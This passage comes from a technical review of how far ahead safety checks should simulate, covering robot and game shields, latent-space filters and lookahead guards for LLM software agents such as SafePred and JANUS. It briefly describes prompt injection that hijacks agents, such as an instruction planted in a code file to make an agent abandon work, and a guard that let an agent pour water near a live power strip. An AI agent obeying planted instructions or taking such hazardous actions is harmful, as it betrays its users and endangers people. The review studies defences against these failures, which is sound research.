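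Doubling the horizon halves the permitted distance and quadruples the data that the theory requires. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next squares, the 2023 paper's bound on learning by counting would require about 57 million tries of each action in each square at a horizon of 30 steps, and about four times as many at 60. These are worst-case figures, and the model may need this accuracy only in states that matter for safety.

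The critic extends the horizon without further simulation, but it can hide risks. With a discount factor of 0.997, a rollout counts as safe if its total cost is below about 9.2. Suppose none of the 512 rollouts has a violation in the first 15 steps, but each ends in a state with a 50 per cent chance of a violation soon afterwards. An accurate critic estimates the remaining cost at about 5, so all 512 rollouts count as safe, and the check passes an action with five times the accepted risk. Full 30-step rollouts would reveal this risk if the model were accurate. The critic therefore adds protection mainly against violations that have become almost certain by step 15.

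Goodall and Belardinelli tested the method on five Atari games, with one training run of 10 million steps per game. The violations in the table include those that occurred while the world model and backup policy were still learning.

| Game | Violations, no shield | Violations, shield | Best score, no shield | Best score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
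| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

Violations fell in every game, by 21 to 97 per cent. Scores held up partly because a player who loses a life in these games usually loses points too.

In the 2024 paper, a simulated vehicle had to reach a series of goals without entering hazardous areas, a task in which safety and reward conflicted. The learned policy kept proposing the shortest path through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking. Goodall and Belardinelli fixed this by also penalising the learned policy for predicted violations. In the simplest task, three versions of the method caused 9,400 to 13,900 violations on average, compared with 25,000 for a learner that used only a penalty. In a harder task, they caused about 30,000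 violations, compared with 52,000 for the penalty-only learner, but the average return fell from 15.8 to between 9.2 and 10.6.

All these tests compare one shield with other methods at a fixed rollout length of 15 steps and horizon of 30, so they show that the shield reduces violations but not how the horizon affects its performance. An earlier shield for the same games looked only 5 steps ahead, but it searched every path in an exact copy of the game. Comparing the two shields would not isolate the effect of the horizon, because their models and search methods also differ.

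### Safety filters inside a world model

Another family of filters uses the world model mainly for training. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) introduced the approach for hazards that are hard to describe in equations, such as spills. A world model compresses camera images into an internal state z, which has 544 numbers in one of the experiments. A classifier ℓ(z) learns from labelled examples to give negative values to failures. The filter then trains a critic V entirely on transitions that the world model imagines:

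```
V(z) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(z) + γ · min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) }
```

Here z′ is the predicted next state, and the maximum is over all actions. The equation resembles the one in *λ-Reachability*, but larger values mean more safety. The critic also assumes the best action instead of a fixed policy's action. Assuming the best action removes one problem with the four-legged robot's labels, because a mistake by an early policy no longer makes a recoverable state look unsafe.

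At run time, the filter simulates only one step. It passes the action if V(z′) is above a threshold, and otherwise a safety policy takes over. Errors over a long horizon can still affect the filter, because the discount factor γ sets V's horizon and the model's errors enter the critic V during training. If these errors change the value of the next state by at most e, V can be wrong by up to γ·e/(1 − γ), which is 19e for γ = 0.95 and 99e for γ = 0.99.

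Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of such an error. A simulated car had to avoid a circle and a rectangle, but the training data contained no examples of the car entering the rectangle. When the world model simulated the car driving into the rectangle, the next predicted image showed the car in a safe place elsewhere, so a critic trained on this prediction rates crashing as a way to reach safety.

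To fix this, Seo and colleagues count unfamiliar transitions as failures. Several networks learn to predict the next internal state, and the filter measures how much they disagree after subtracting the randomness each network predicts. The researchers use conformal prediction to set a limit on this disagreement, and any transition beyond it counts as a failure, whereas NEUBAY stops its rollouts at a similar limit. In tests with a robot arm, including one where a person used it to play Jenga, the filter steered the arm back towards familiar situations.

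This reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and the balance depends on the horizon. A state counts as safe only if some imagined future stays both safe and familiar. With a larger γ, a distant unfamiliar transition lowers the value more, so the filter may reject a safe action because the training data don't cover what could follow it.

Disagreement among the networks also fails to reveal errors that they all share. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on 1,500 runs of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks' predictions still agreed throughout the area, so the filter of Seo and colleagues didn't become more cautious, and the car hit an obstacle. Another filter adjusted its threshold according to how well the critic matched its training target. It failed too, because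 the critic was consistent with the wrong model.

Cao and Bansal measure the error directly. At every step, their filter compares the internal state the model predicted with the one computed from the new camera image. It sets a radius that should cover a chosen share of these errors, and widens it after a larger error than expected. The filter then searches the states within this radius of the next prediction and uses the lowest V it finds. In the slippery area, the radius grew and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal also report that, in further simulations and on a real robot, their filter led to fewer failures than other latent filters without reducing task completion.

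The method has two limits that matter for long horizons. It can detect an error only after it occurs, so the car has to enter the slippery area first. The radius also reflects the error of one step, whereas V covers the whole future. A car that moves 1.5 times as fast as predicted is off by half a predicted step after one step and by ten predicted steps after 20. Measuring the error again at every step helps only if the safety policy still has room to act. The theoretical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but does not directly limit how often the car crashes.

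No margin can recover information that the world model has discarded. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) examines cases where a safe and an unsafe state have the same internal representation, so the filter must treat them alike. If 30 per cent of the situations behind one representation are unsafe, the filter must either pass them all or reject them all, including the 70 per cent that are safe. The study uses labelled transitions to measure how cautious this forces a filter to be. It compares three designs: a safety classifier on top of a finished world model, a world model also trained on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on safety labels.

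A longer horizon may make the problem worse because more details become relevant. A slightly loose wheel hardly affects the next five steps of a drive but may determine the outcome of the next 500. Training an encoder to predict the next few images does little to make it retain information about the wheel.

### Dangers that a longer prediction misses

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, argue that a longer prediction doesn't by itself ensure long-term safety. Decisions that are acceptable one at a time can add up to a dangerous outcome. A car that merges slightly too assertively may avoid a collision but force the cars behind it to brake suddenly, one after another. A car that always waits may cause a deadlock or make other drivers behave less predictably.

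They propose that a system should also remember its failures, near misses, recoveries and wrong assumptions. A prediction starts afresh at every step, so a filter can repeat the same misjudgement at each junction, however far ahead it looks. They present only a conceptual argument, with no experiments, so they don't show how much such a memory would help.

The examples are consistent with the result that a longer horizon can't add mistakes when the model is exact and the search is complete. In the merging example, the car itself may stay safe forever. Even with a longer horizon, the check misses the danger if its constraints cover only that car or if its model leaves out how other drivers react.

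Ma and colleagues also point out that the most likely future may not be the right basis for choosing an action. Suppose a car is about to turn left and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. In a check like Goodall and Belardinelli's, the pedestrian would appear in at least one of 512 rollouts only about 40 per cent of the time, even with an exact model. One such rollout wouldn't block the turn, because the check allows up to five unsafe rollouts. Longer rollouts wouldn't change this if the pedestrian could only appear in the first second. The designer would have to accept less risk for severe outcomes, or simulate the hidden pedestrian deliberately.

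## Checks that predict what a software agent's action will lead to

A software agent is a language model that works on a computer by clicking, typing, running commands or calling other programs. Some of its actions are hard to undo, such as deleting files, publishing a private document or emailing the wrong person. A lookahead check for such an agent uses a language model as its world model. Before an action runs, the world model predicts in words what the action would cause, and the check compares this prediction with a written safety policy.

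The idea comes from planners that use the same kind of prediction to complete more tasks. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes their common pattern, in which the agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts the result of each, and a scoring rule picks the best. The simplest of these planners look only one or a few steps ahead.

### Deleting old files

Suppose an agent has to free up space on a company's server and proposes to delete every file in a folder that nobody has opened for two years. A check could predict the following chain of consequences, with made-up but plausible probabilities.

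| Step | Predicted consequence | Chance, given the steps before | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The command deletes the files | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | No backup copy remains | 60% | 59% |
| 3 | Somebody needs one of the files within a year | 30% | 18% |
| 4 | Nobody can recreate it in time | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | The company has to pay a large fine | 20% | 1.8% |

The first prediction follows from the command itself, and the check can verify the second by looking up the backup settings. From the third step on, the predictions are guesses about what people will do. If the last four estimates are all wrong by a factor of 1.5 in the same direction, the true chance of a fine could be as low as 0.4 per cent or as high as 9 per cent.

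The effect of a longer forecast depends on the rule the check applies to it. If the check blocks any action that could lead to serious harm, it will reject almost every deletion, because a five-step path to serious harm can be imagined for nearly any file. A check that blocks only probable harm will allow those same deletions, since each added step makes the predicted outcome less likely. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its severity would avoid both mistakes, but someone would have to assign a number to the severity of every outcome.

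The second step is the most useful one to get right, because the rest of the chain hardly matters if the agent moves the files to an archive instead of deleting them.

### What differs from physical control

For the cart in front of the wall, prediction error is a distance in metres, so the designer can add a margin for it. The difference between a predicted web page and the real one can't be measured this way. A description can get every button right and still omit the fact that matters, such as that a backup is switched off. The error bound and constraint tightening therefore have no direct equivalent for web pages.

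Software agents also lack an agreed terminal safe set. A robot that stands still in an empty room is safe, but an idle computer may still be sharing a confidential file through a public link. The closest equivalent is a state from which someone can undo everything the agent has done, but an agent can't reach such a state once it has sent an email.

The possible outcomes are also open-ended. A robot's model has a fixed list of state variables, but the next web page can contain anything, including instructions planted by an attacker. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) borrow runtime checks from robotics for conversational systems. They concede that their framework gives no absolute guarantee, because the system's estimate of the situation is uncertain and social norms are hard to turn into rules.

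The usual fallback is to do nothing or ask a person. This is often safer than a vehicle's fallback, because most software tasks can wait. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and a person who has to approve all 200 steps of a task may stop reading the requests.

### SafePred

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEPRED*, built a check for agents that operate a desktop computer. In advance, a language model extracts rules from safety documents and merges duplicates. A general rule that every action must serve the user's task completes the list. The check then handles each proposed action like this:

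1. The world model receives the contents of the screen as text, the action, the user's task, the rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
2. It predicts the short-term result, meaning what will change on the screen.
3. It predicts the long-term impact, such as whether the action advances the task, blocks later steps or does something irreversible.
4. It lists the rules that the action would break and gives a risk score.
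5. If the score is 0.7 or less, the action runs. Otherwise the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

The model writes the long-term prediction as a summary, without simulating the steps in between. Chen and colleagues chose this design because errors build up in multi-step predictions and because an attacker can introduce a new danger at any later step. The summary therefore has no fixed horizon.

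In one test, the agent had to run a script that required the administrator's password. SafePred predicted that the agent would type the word "password", that the login would fail, and that the guessed password could end up in logs. It blocked the action, and the agent waited for the user to type the password. In another test, an attacker had planted an instruction in a code file to stop work immediately. The agent was about to give up, as the attacker wanted, but SafePred flagged this too.

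The researchers tested SafePred with an agent based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They used 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm, which cover planted instructions and the agent's own misbehaviour, and WASP, which tests whether planted instructions can hijack an agent on websites. They mainly compared SafePred with HarmonyGuard, which judges each action without predicting its consequences.

| | OS-Harm, rules kept | OS-Harm, tasks completed | WASP, rules kept | WASP, tasks completed |
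|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred blocked harm without reducing useful work, probably because it gives the agent guidance on what to do instead. It used 86 per cent more text tokens than the unguarded agent on OS-Harm, and the average run took about three times as long.

There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classed 44 of the OS-Harm tasks as long-term risks. The agent kept the rules in 41 of them without a guard and in all 44 with SafePred. When the long-term prediction was removed, the number fell to 41, so the evidence for that component comes from only three tasks. The published completion rate with SafePred is 35 per cent for these 44 tasks, the same as for all 100, but the results for the other 56 imply 25 per cent, or 11 of the 44.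 The unguarded agent completed 10.

SafePred mainly failed when the world model treated planted instructions as ordinary warnings. Chen and colleagues add that vague rules lead to wrong verdicts even when the prediction is accurate. Smaller world models without special training often wrongly rated reasonable exploration as high-risk.

### JANUS

SafePred mostly relies on general-purpose models. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) instead trained a guard to predict delayed risks from the first part of a run. They used language models to simulate runs, cut the runs at decision points and had GPT-5.5 label each first part as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe. The resulting 75,180 examples each include a summary of how the run continued.

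The guard, called Vanguard, is a model with 8 billion parameters that learns two tasks:

1. From the first part of a run, it writes eight alternative forecasts of what the agent will do next.
2. For each forecast, it gives eight safety verdicts. A verdict earns a reward mainly for matching the label.
3. Each forecast earns half its reward for resembling the real continuation and half for leading to correct verdicts.

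The second half of this reward teaches the guard to forecast the details that matter for safety. In use, the guard writes one forecast and one verdict before each action. It blocks only the actions it labels unsafe, so actions it labels potentially unsafe still run.

Across four sets of tests, the rate of harmful outcomes was 39.7 per cent without a guard, 7.1 per cent with Vanguard, and an average of 23.0 per cent with six other defences. On 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, one of the four sets, the agent completed 68.0 per cent with or without Vanguard, and an average of 62.9 per cent with the other defences. The researchers measured the effect on harmless work only on these tasks.

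They also changed parts of the method. In this table, the harm rates are averages over three of the test sets.

| Version | Harmful outcomes | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 43.2% | 68.0% |
| Vanguard | 7.2% | 68.0% |
| No forecast when in use | 12.3% | 55.7% |
| Never trained to forecast | 14.9% | 52.6% |
| Given the real continuation | 5.2% | 68.0% |
| Forecast reward three-quarters from verdicts | 3.4% | 46.4% |

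Forecasting reduced both kinds of mistake. Replacing the forecast with the real continuation lowered the harm rate only from 7.2 to 5.2 per cent, so most of the remaining harm doesn't come from wrong forecasts. The last row shows less harm but about a third less useful work. Xiong and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

### Tests by other teams

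Other researchers have obtained weaker results with SafePred. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran it on SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up over several steps, and reported the results in *DreamGuard*. SafePred flagged safe runs more often than unsafe ones (44.4 per cent against 37.0 per cent) and took 7.7 seconds per call. The team's own guard, a small recurrent network, flagged 96.3 per cent of the unsafe runs and 3.7 per cent of the safe ones, and took 0.03 seconds. However, it had an advantage because it was trained on other runs from the same collection. The percentages also suggest that the test included only a few dozen runs.

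Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested SafePred's style of prediction with newer models. In one condition, a guard blocked actions it predicted to be risky. The researchers scored the office tasks, which had rules about tools and data, from 0 to 100 for rule-keeping and completion. For the simulated household tasks, the table shows the share of runs confirmed to be both safe and successful. Each cell gives the result without the guard, then with it.

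| Agent and guard model | Office, rules kept | Office, work completed | Household, safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The guard improved rule-keeping in the office for all four models, but three of them completed less work. In the household, only one improved. The guarded agents used 6.3 times as many tokens as the unguarded ones in the office and 3.2 times as many in the household.

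Some of the safety gain doesn't depend on good predictions, because an agent that can hardly do anything breaks few rules. When Zhao and colleagues reversed the guard's verdicts, the Qwen agent's rule-keeping score rose to 90.1, while its work score fell to 13.7.

In one household run, the guard's fallback failed. The guard stopped an agent from pouring water next to a live power strip and told it to switch the strip off first, but the strip had no switch the agent could use. When the agent proposed pouring again, the guard lowered the action's risk score to 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, and the agent poured the water with the strip still on.

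### What happened at each depth

The SafePred and JANUS studies show that prediction can help, but they don't show how many steps ahead is best, because neither varied that number. JANUS's closest test varied how much of a run's past the guard could see, rather than how far ahead it predicted. Harmful outcomes averaged 28.0 per cent when the guard saw the first quarter of the run and 7.2 per cent when it saw everything up to the current action.

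Zhao and colleagues varied the horizon using recorded runs. Given the history and a proposed action, a model predicted whether that action or a particular later one would be risky. The predictions went up to the sixth action in the office setting and the third in the household setting. Several models detected a much smaller share of risky actions after the first step, although the decline wasn't steady and some household results recovered. Overall accuracy often stayed high because most actions are safe, so a model can score well by rarely predicting danger.

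This test is harder than a guard's task. If a model predicts a leak at the fourth action and it happens at the fifth, its predictions for both actions count as wrong, but a guard using them could still have prevented the leak. Zhao and colleagues also didn't use predictions at different horizons to control a running agent, so the effect of horizon length on blocked harm and lost work remains unknown.

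Studies of planners offer some indirect evidence. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (2024) tested WebDreamer, a planner based on GPT-4o, on live websites with horizons of 1, 2 and 3 steps. All three beat an agent without lookahead, but the benefit was smaller at 2 and 3 steps than at 1. To simulate more than one step, the model had to invent the next actions, and it often chose plausible ones that the predicted page didn't offer. The imagined futures all looked fairly good, so the planner could no longer distinguish between the possible first actions. In a safety check, the same bias could make a dangerous action look harmless.

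*Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) compared the same depths in text-based games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Depth | Household task 3 | Household task 5 | Household task 90 | Crafting game | Grid game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 6 | 15 | 294 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 13 | 218 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 21 | 35 | 119 | 32 |

Depth 3 scored highest in three games and depth 1 in two. The margins of error are as large as 327 points, so the table doesn't show that any one depth is best.

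Even a single step of lookahead can add little if the agent's own model makes the prediction. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, gave three models four possible actions at a time in a text-based household. Showing the models the true result of each action raised their share of correct choices by 8 to 11 percentage points, but their own predictions changed it by at most 1.2 points. Often the models either failed to foresee that an action wouldn't work or already knew that it wouldn't. Over whole tasks, one model's predictions raised its success rate from 81.3 to 90.3 per cent, but notes that only repeated what the agent had seen earlier produced two-thirds of that gain.

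The useful depth probably also depends on the model. *LLM-BabyBench* (2025) measured how long a plan can be before a model fails half the time in a simple grid world. The limit was about 30 actions for the best model and under 7 for the weakest. WebDreamer's results with GPT-4o may therefore understate how far newer models can usefully look ahead, although real websites are much less predictable than a grid.

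### Harms that appear many actions later

Looking one step ahead can't prevent some harms, because the damage becomes visible only after it's too late to prevent. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that changes a computer's main Python installation to get a project running. The project works, so the immediate result looks good. But other programs depend on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the whole system. Xiong and colleagues describe a similar case where an agent updates a graphics driver to train a model and breaks a 3D-lighting tool it had set up earlier.

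A check that keeps a record of earlier actions can sometimes prevent the same harm as one with a longer horizon. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to it. The check can prevent the leak at the last action if it has recorded where the file came from. Looking ahead from the first action would give an earlier warning, but it would also make many harmless file searches look suspicious.

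Lookahead matters most when an action is irreversible and its harm appears only later. An agent that deletes old logs to save space may cause no trouble until an auditor asks for them months afterwards. Chen and colleagues note that existing tests mostly contain immediate violations and rarely include delayed or cumulative harm. Such tests can reveal the extra errors of a longer forecast, but they contain few cases where it could help.

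## How to choose the horizon

Every lookahead has to evaluate the last state it simulates. A reward planner does this with an estimate of the cost or reward still to come, and a safety check does it with a terminal safe set or a safety critic. This evaluation has its own error. Each extra simulated step adds model error, but it also moves the evaluation further into the future, where its error matters less. The best horizon depends on which error is larger and how quickly the effect of each changes as the horizon grows.

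### Model error against terminal error

Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter work out this trade-off in *Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (2023). They study a linear system with a quadratic cost, which grows with the square of the distance from a target and the square of the control effort. The planner replans at every step, using an estimated model for the next N steps and an estimate of the cost after that. They compare the planner's long-run average cost with that of an ideal controller, which knows the exact model and looks infinitely far ahead.

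The planner works backwards from the end of the plan. It starts with the estimate of the remaining cost, which has an error of at most p. Each step back multiplies the inherited error by a factor q and adds a new error m, which comes from the model. In simplified form, the error E(N) that reaches the first action is

```
E(1)   = p
E(N+1) = q · E(N) + m

E(N+1) − E(N) = q^(N−1) · (m − (1−q) · p)
```

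and the extra cost is at most a constant times (ε + E(N))², where ε is the error in the model's coefficients. This resembles the earlier bound on prediction error, but q is below 1 even for an unstable system if the model is accurate enough. The planner assumes that its later actions will respond to the state the system has reached, and these responses pull the system back towards the target.

The last line explains the main result. An extra step removes some terminal error and adds some model error, and both amounts shrink by the same factor q from one step to the next. Whichever is larger at the first step therefore stays larger at every later step. If p is greater than m/(1−q), every extra step improves the bound, so the best horizon is infinite. If p is smaller, every extra step makes the bound worse, and the best horizon is 1. With q = 0.8 and m = 0.02, the dividing line is p = 0.1:

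| Horizon | Error if p = 0.5 | Error if p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 5 steps | 0.26 | 0.080 |
| 10 steps | 0.15 | 0.093 |
| 20 steps | 0.11 | 0.099 |

The theorem of Janner and colleagues gave intermediate horizons, such as 11 or 69 steps, because in it each extra step adds less benefit than the last but the same amount of model error.

The full theorem uses two values of q, with faster decay once N exceeds the controllability index. This index is the number of steps needed to steer the system to any chosen state. In some cases the bound rises until N reaches the index and then falls, but its lowest value is still at one end of the range of horizons. When the best horizon is infinite, a finite one slightly above the index can achieve nearly the same cost.

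Shi and colleagues tested this on five random systems with 10 state variables, 2 inputs and a controllability index of 5. They perturbed each model and its terminal cost in five ways, giving 25 controllers. Most performed best either at N = 1 or at the longest horizons, and no controller's performance changed much beyond N = 5. A few did best in between, including two with optima at N = 2 and N = 3, but they performed only slightly better there than at a long horizon.

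Many planners use no terminal estimate, which amounts to setting the remaining cost to zero. This makes the terminal error so large that a longer horizon always improves the bound. At N = 1 such a planner does nothing, because any action takes effort now and brings benefits only later.

If the model improves during operation, the horizon should grow with it. For a planner without a terminal estimate, the extra cost is at most a constant times (μ^(N−1) + ε)², where N is the horizon, ε is the model error and μ is a number below 1. Lengthening the horizon therefore helps little until ε is small enough that μ^(N−1) makes up most of the sum. In the learning scheme that Shi and colleagues analyse, ε shrinks with the fourth root of the running time, so they let N grow with the logarithm of time. For μ = 0.8, their formula adds about 2.6 steps each time the running time grows tenfold. In 100 simulated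 runs of a small system, the total extra cost grew in proportion to time with a fixed horizon of 3, but only with the square root of time when the horizon grew.

### Why a bound on cost is not a safety result

The linear-quadratic problem has no limits on states or actions, so it can't represent a wall. Its quadratic cost is the same for stopping 1 metre short of the target as for stopping 1 metre past it, even if the wall is half a metre past the target. The cost is also a long-run average, so a low cost doesn't rule out a single crash.

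The bound is also a worst case over all models within a given distance of the real system, so the horizon with the lowest worst-case cost may not have the lowest real cost. The controllers with optima at 2 and 3 steps are an example.

Whether the terminal safe set leaves out safe states or includes doomed ones matters as much as the size of the error. A longer horizon can remove the false rejections that a small set causes. But if the set includes some doomed states, a longer horizon gives the search more ways to reach them. So a designer who is unsure of the set's boundary should shrink the set and lengthen the horizon as far as the model allows.

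A short lookahead is enough when the terminal set or critic is more reliable than a long rollout. If the terminal set or critic is crude, the check needs a longer horizon and a model accurate enough to predict that far ahead.

### Computing a horizon under model mismatch

Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, extend the analysis to nonlinear systems with limits on the inputs. "Certainty equivalence" means that the planner treats its estimated model as if it were correct, with no safety margin. They prove that the real system settles at its target if

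```
a(N) + b(N, δ) < 1
```

where δ is the largest possible error in the model's parameters. The term a(N) is the price of stopping after N steps, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The term b(N, δ) is the price of the wrong model. Let L be the stretching factor from the earlier error bound. As N grows, b stays bounded if L is below 1, grows in proportion to N if L is 1, and can grow like L^(2N) if L is above 1. With L at 1 or more, a horizon can therefore be too long for the guarantee as well as too short.

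When the condition holds, they can also limit how much more the controller costs than an ideal one that knows the real system:

```
real cost / ideal cost  ≤  (1 + min{ g, d(N, δ) }) / (1 − a(N) − b(N, δ))
```

Here g is a constant and d(N, δ) is another mismatch term that can grow with N. A computer can evaluate the right-hand side for every N and pick the N that gives the smallest value. The calculation needs the estimated model and δ, but not the real system. Liu and colleagues recommend the result only as a "coarse warm start" for tuning.

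*Stability and Performance Analysis of Model Predictive Control of Uncertain Linear Systems* (Liu, Shi and De Schutter, 2024) compares horizons of 6 to 10 steps in an example with two state variables and one input. Without control, small deviations in this system grow by about 12 per cent per step. The comparison used 100 estimated models, each with an error of at most 0.005. The bound on the real cost was lowest at a horizon of 7 steps. However, the real cost exceeded the ideal cost of 0.20229 by only 0.00005 to 0.00011, or about 0.02 to 0.05 per cent, and this excess hardly changed with the horizon. Choosing 7 steps over 10 therefore made almost no practical difference.

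In a nonlinear example with horizons of 5 to 30 steps, the real cost depended more on the direction of the parameter error than on the horizon. The bound can't reflect this, because δ measures only the size of the error. In a safety check, the direction can determine which mistake occurs. Suppose the model assumes that the cart brakes at 5 m/s², and so predicts that it needs 10 metres to stop from 10 m/s. If the real figure is 4.5, the cart needs 11.1 metres, and the check may pass a fatal action. If the real figure is 5.5, the cart needs 9.1 metres, and the check only makes it brake earlier than necessary.

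Neither paper includes limits on states. Liu and colleagues leave them out because compounding error can grow without bound, and a planner that must respect such limits generally needs constraint tightening or a similar protection. Both papers' formulas can therefore help in choosing a starting horizon, but they can't show that it is safe.

### Horizons that change with the state

A model may be accurate in an open room and poor near a doorway, so one horizon for both wastes accuracy in the room or trusts bad predictions at the door. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a network to estimate how much model error lies ahead of each state. Let W(s, a) be the distance between the next state the model predicts and the one that really follows. The network learns the total error over the next h steps from

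```
E(s, a, h) = W(s, a) + γ · E(s′, a′, h−1),     E(s, a, 0) = 0
```

where s′ is the real next state and a′ the next action. This is how a critic learns future reward, except that the "reward" here is model error. The training uses recorded transitions that the algorithm already has, so it needs no extra experiments.

Their method, AdaMVE, doesn't stop at a fixed error, because the effect of a given state error on the estimated reward is unknown. Instead, it computes a value estimate for every horizon from 0 to a maximum and averages them, with weights proportional to

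```
exp( −E(s, h) / τ )
```

where E(s, h) is the error estimate for state s and τ sets how strongly the method avoids error. With a maximum of 5 steps and no model error, all six horizons get equal weight and the average is 2.5 steps. At the τ of 0.01 used in the experiments, an error that grows by just 0.01 per step reduces the average to about 0.6.

Xiao and colleagues first tested AdaMVE in a grid world with four rooms, using a model that was perfect in three of them and predicted random positions in the fourth. A learner with a fixed horizon of 5 steps failed to converge. AdaMVE reduced its horizon to almost zero in the fourth room, kept longer ones elsewhere, and learned faster than an algorithm without a model. It also beat fixed horizons of 1 and 3 steps. In another test, a simulated point mass had to navigate a maze using a model trained in an open space, so its predictions didn't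 account for walls. AdaMVE again beat both the fixed horizon and the algorithm without a model.

The advantage disappeared when the model was still learning during the task. The error estimate then described an older version of the model, and plain AdaMVE did no better than the alternatives. AdaMVE improved only after the researchers trained the model on the half of the data with the lowest estimated errors, so that the model specialised in what it could predict well. Among fixed horizons, one step worked best in all of these tests.

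Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, use a hard stop. Like NEUBAY, their algorithm, MACURA, ends a rollout when several networks disagree too much. Each network predicts a normal distribution for the next state, and the algorithm averages the difference between these distributions over all pairs of networks. The rule is

```
continue the rollout while  u(s, a) < κ
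```

where u is the average difference and κ is a threshold. On a standard set of simulated robots, MACURA needed less real data and reached higher final performance than leading algorithms of its type, including that of Janner and colleagues.

Frauenknecht and colleagues support the rule with a theorem. If the model's probabilities differ from the real ones by at most κ at every state in the rollout, the simulated return can exceed the real return by at most

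```
2 · r_max · κ · Σ γ^t · (t+1)        for t = 0, …, T
```

where T is the last step before the real or the simulated system leaves the region of good predictions. Without discounting, the sum is 55 for 10 steps and 210 for 20, so a rollout twice as long needs a threshold almost four times as strict for the same guarantee. In practice, the algorithm replaces the unknown model error with the networks' disagreement. It also can't observe when the real system would leave the region, so it watches only the simulated one.

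### When the model is wrong but confident

MACURA assumes that a model is accurate wherever its networks agree. Where the networks make the same error, as they did in Cao and Bansal's slippery area, MACURA would let the rollout continue at full length, even though the horizon should be short there.

The error estimate in AdaMVE compares predictions with real transitions, so it can detect an error that the networks share, but only in places the system has already visited and after retraining. Disagreement between the networks can give a warning before the system enters an unfamiliar area. A designer can set a limit with each method and use the shorter horizon. Xiao and colleagues also tried a pessimistic version of their estimate, which assumes that the next actions are those with the largest model error. This version still worked when they moved the goal to another room, while estimates tied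 to the old behaviour were less useful and sometimes harmful.

Some filters keep the horizon fixed and adjust the margin. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a filter that compares a critic's earlier scores with target values computed from the states that followed, and uses the errors to adjust when it switches to a safe policy. But the target includes the critic's value of the next state, so a critic whose errors are consistent from one state to the next can still pass the comparison.

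A safer design guarantees safety whatever horizon the rule picks. Mümken and colleagues let the horizon of their drones vary only between a minimum and a maximum, and prove that the drones stay apart at any horizon in this range. A wrong conflict prediction can therefore add computing time or make the flight less smooth, but it doesn't make the drones unsafe. Even if the predictor misses every conflict and the horizon stays at the minimum, the drones pass closer to each other without colliding, as long as the proof's other assumptions hold.

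A minimum horizon matters because a shorter horizon makes a check without a terminal safe set more lenient. If such a check stops its rollouts when the model becomes uncertain, it approves more actions where the model is least certain. When a rollout ends before the system could have reached safety, the check should reject the action or use a critic known to be reliable where the rollout ended.

### A procedure for a safety check

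A designer can find a suitable horizon by measuring two limits and then testing the horizons between them. The example is again the cart, with made-up measurements.

The designer should first find how long the system needs to reach safety by testing the backup controller on the real system, in the worst conditions it is meant to handle. The cart stops from 10 m/s in 2 seconds on a dry floor, but on a wet floor it brakes at only 4 m/s² and needs 2.5 seconds. Adding 0.1 seconds for computing and for the brakes to respond makes the shortest adequate horizon 2.6 seconds. If the speed varies a lot, the designer can calculate this minimum for each speed.

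Next, measure the prediction error over many steps. The designer takes recorded runs that played no part in training, starts a rollout from the measured state, feeds the model the recorded actions, and compares each predicted state with the real one. Four details make the result useful for safety:

- The measurement should cover every step up to the longest horizon under consideration.
- The designer should look at the large errors, such as the 99th percentile, since an average hides the runs that end in a crash.
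- Errors that make the situation look safer than it is need a separate count from errors in the other direction.
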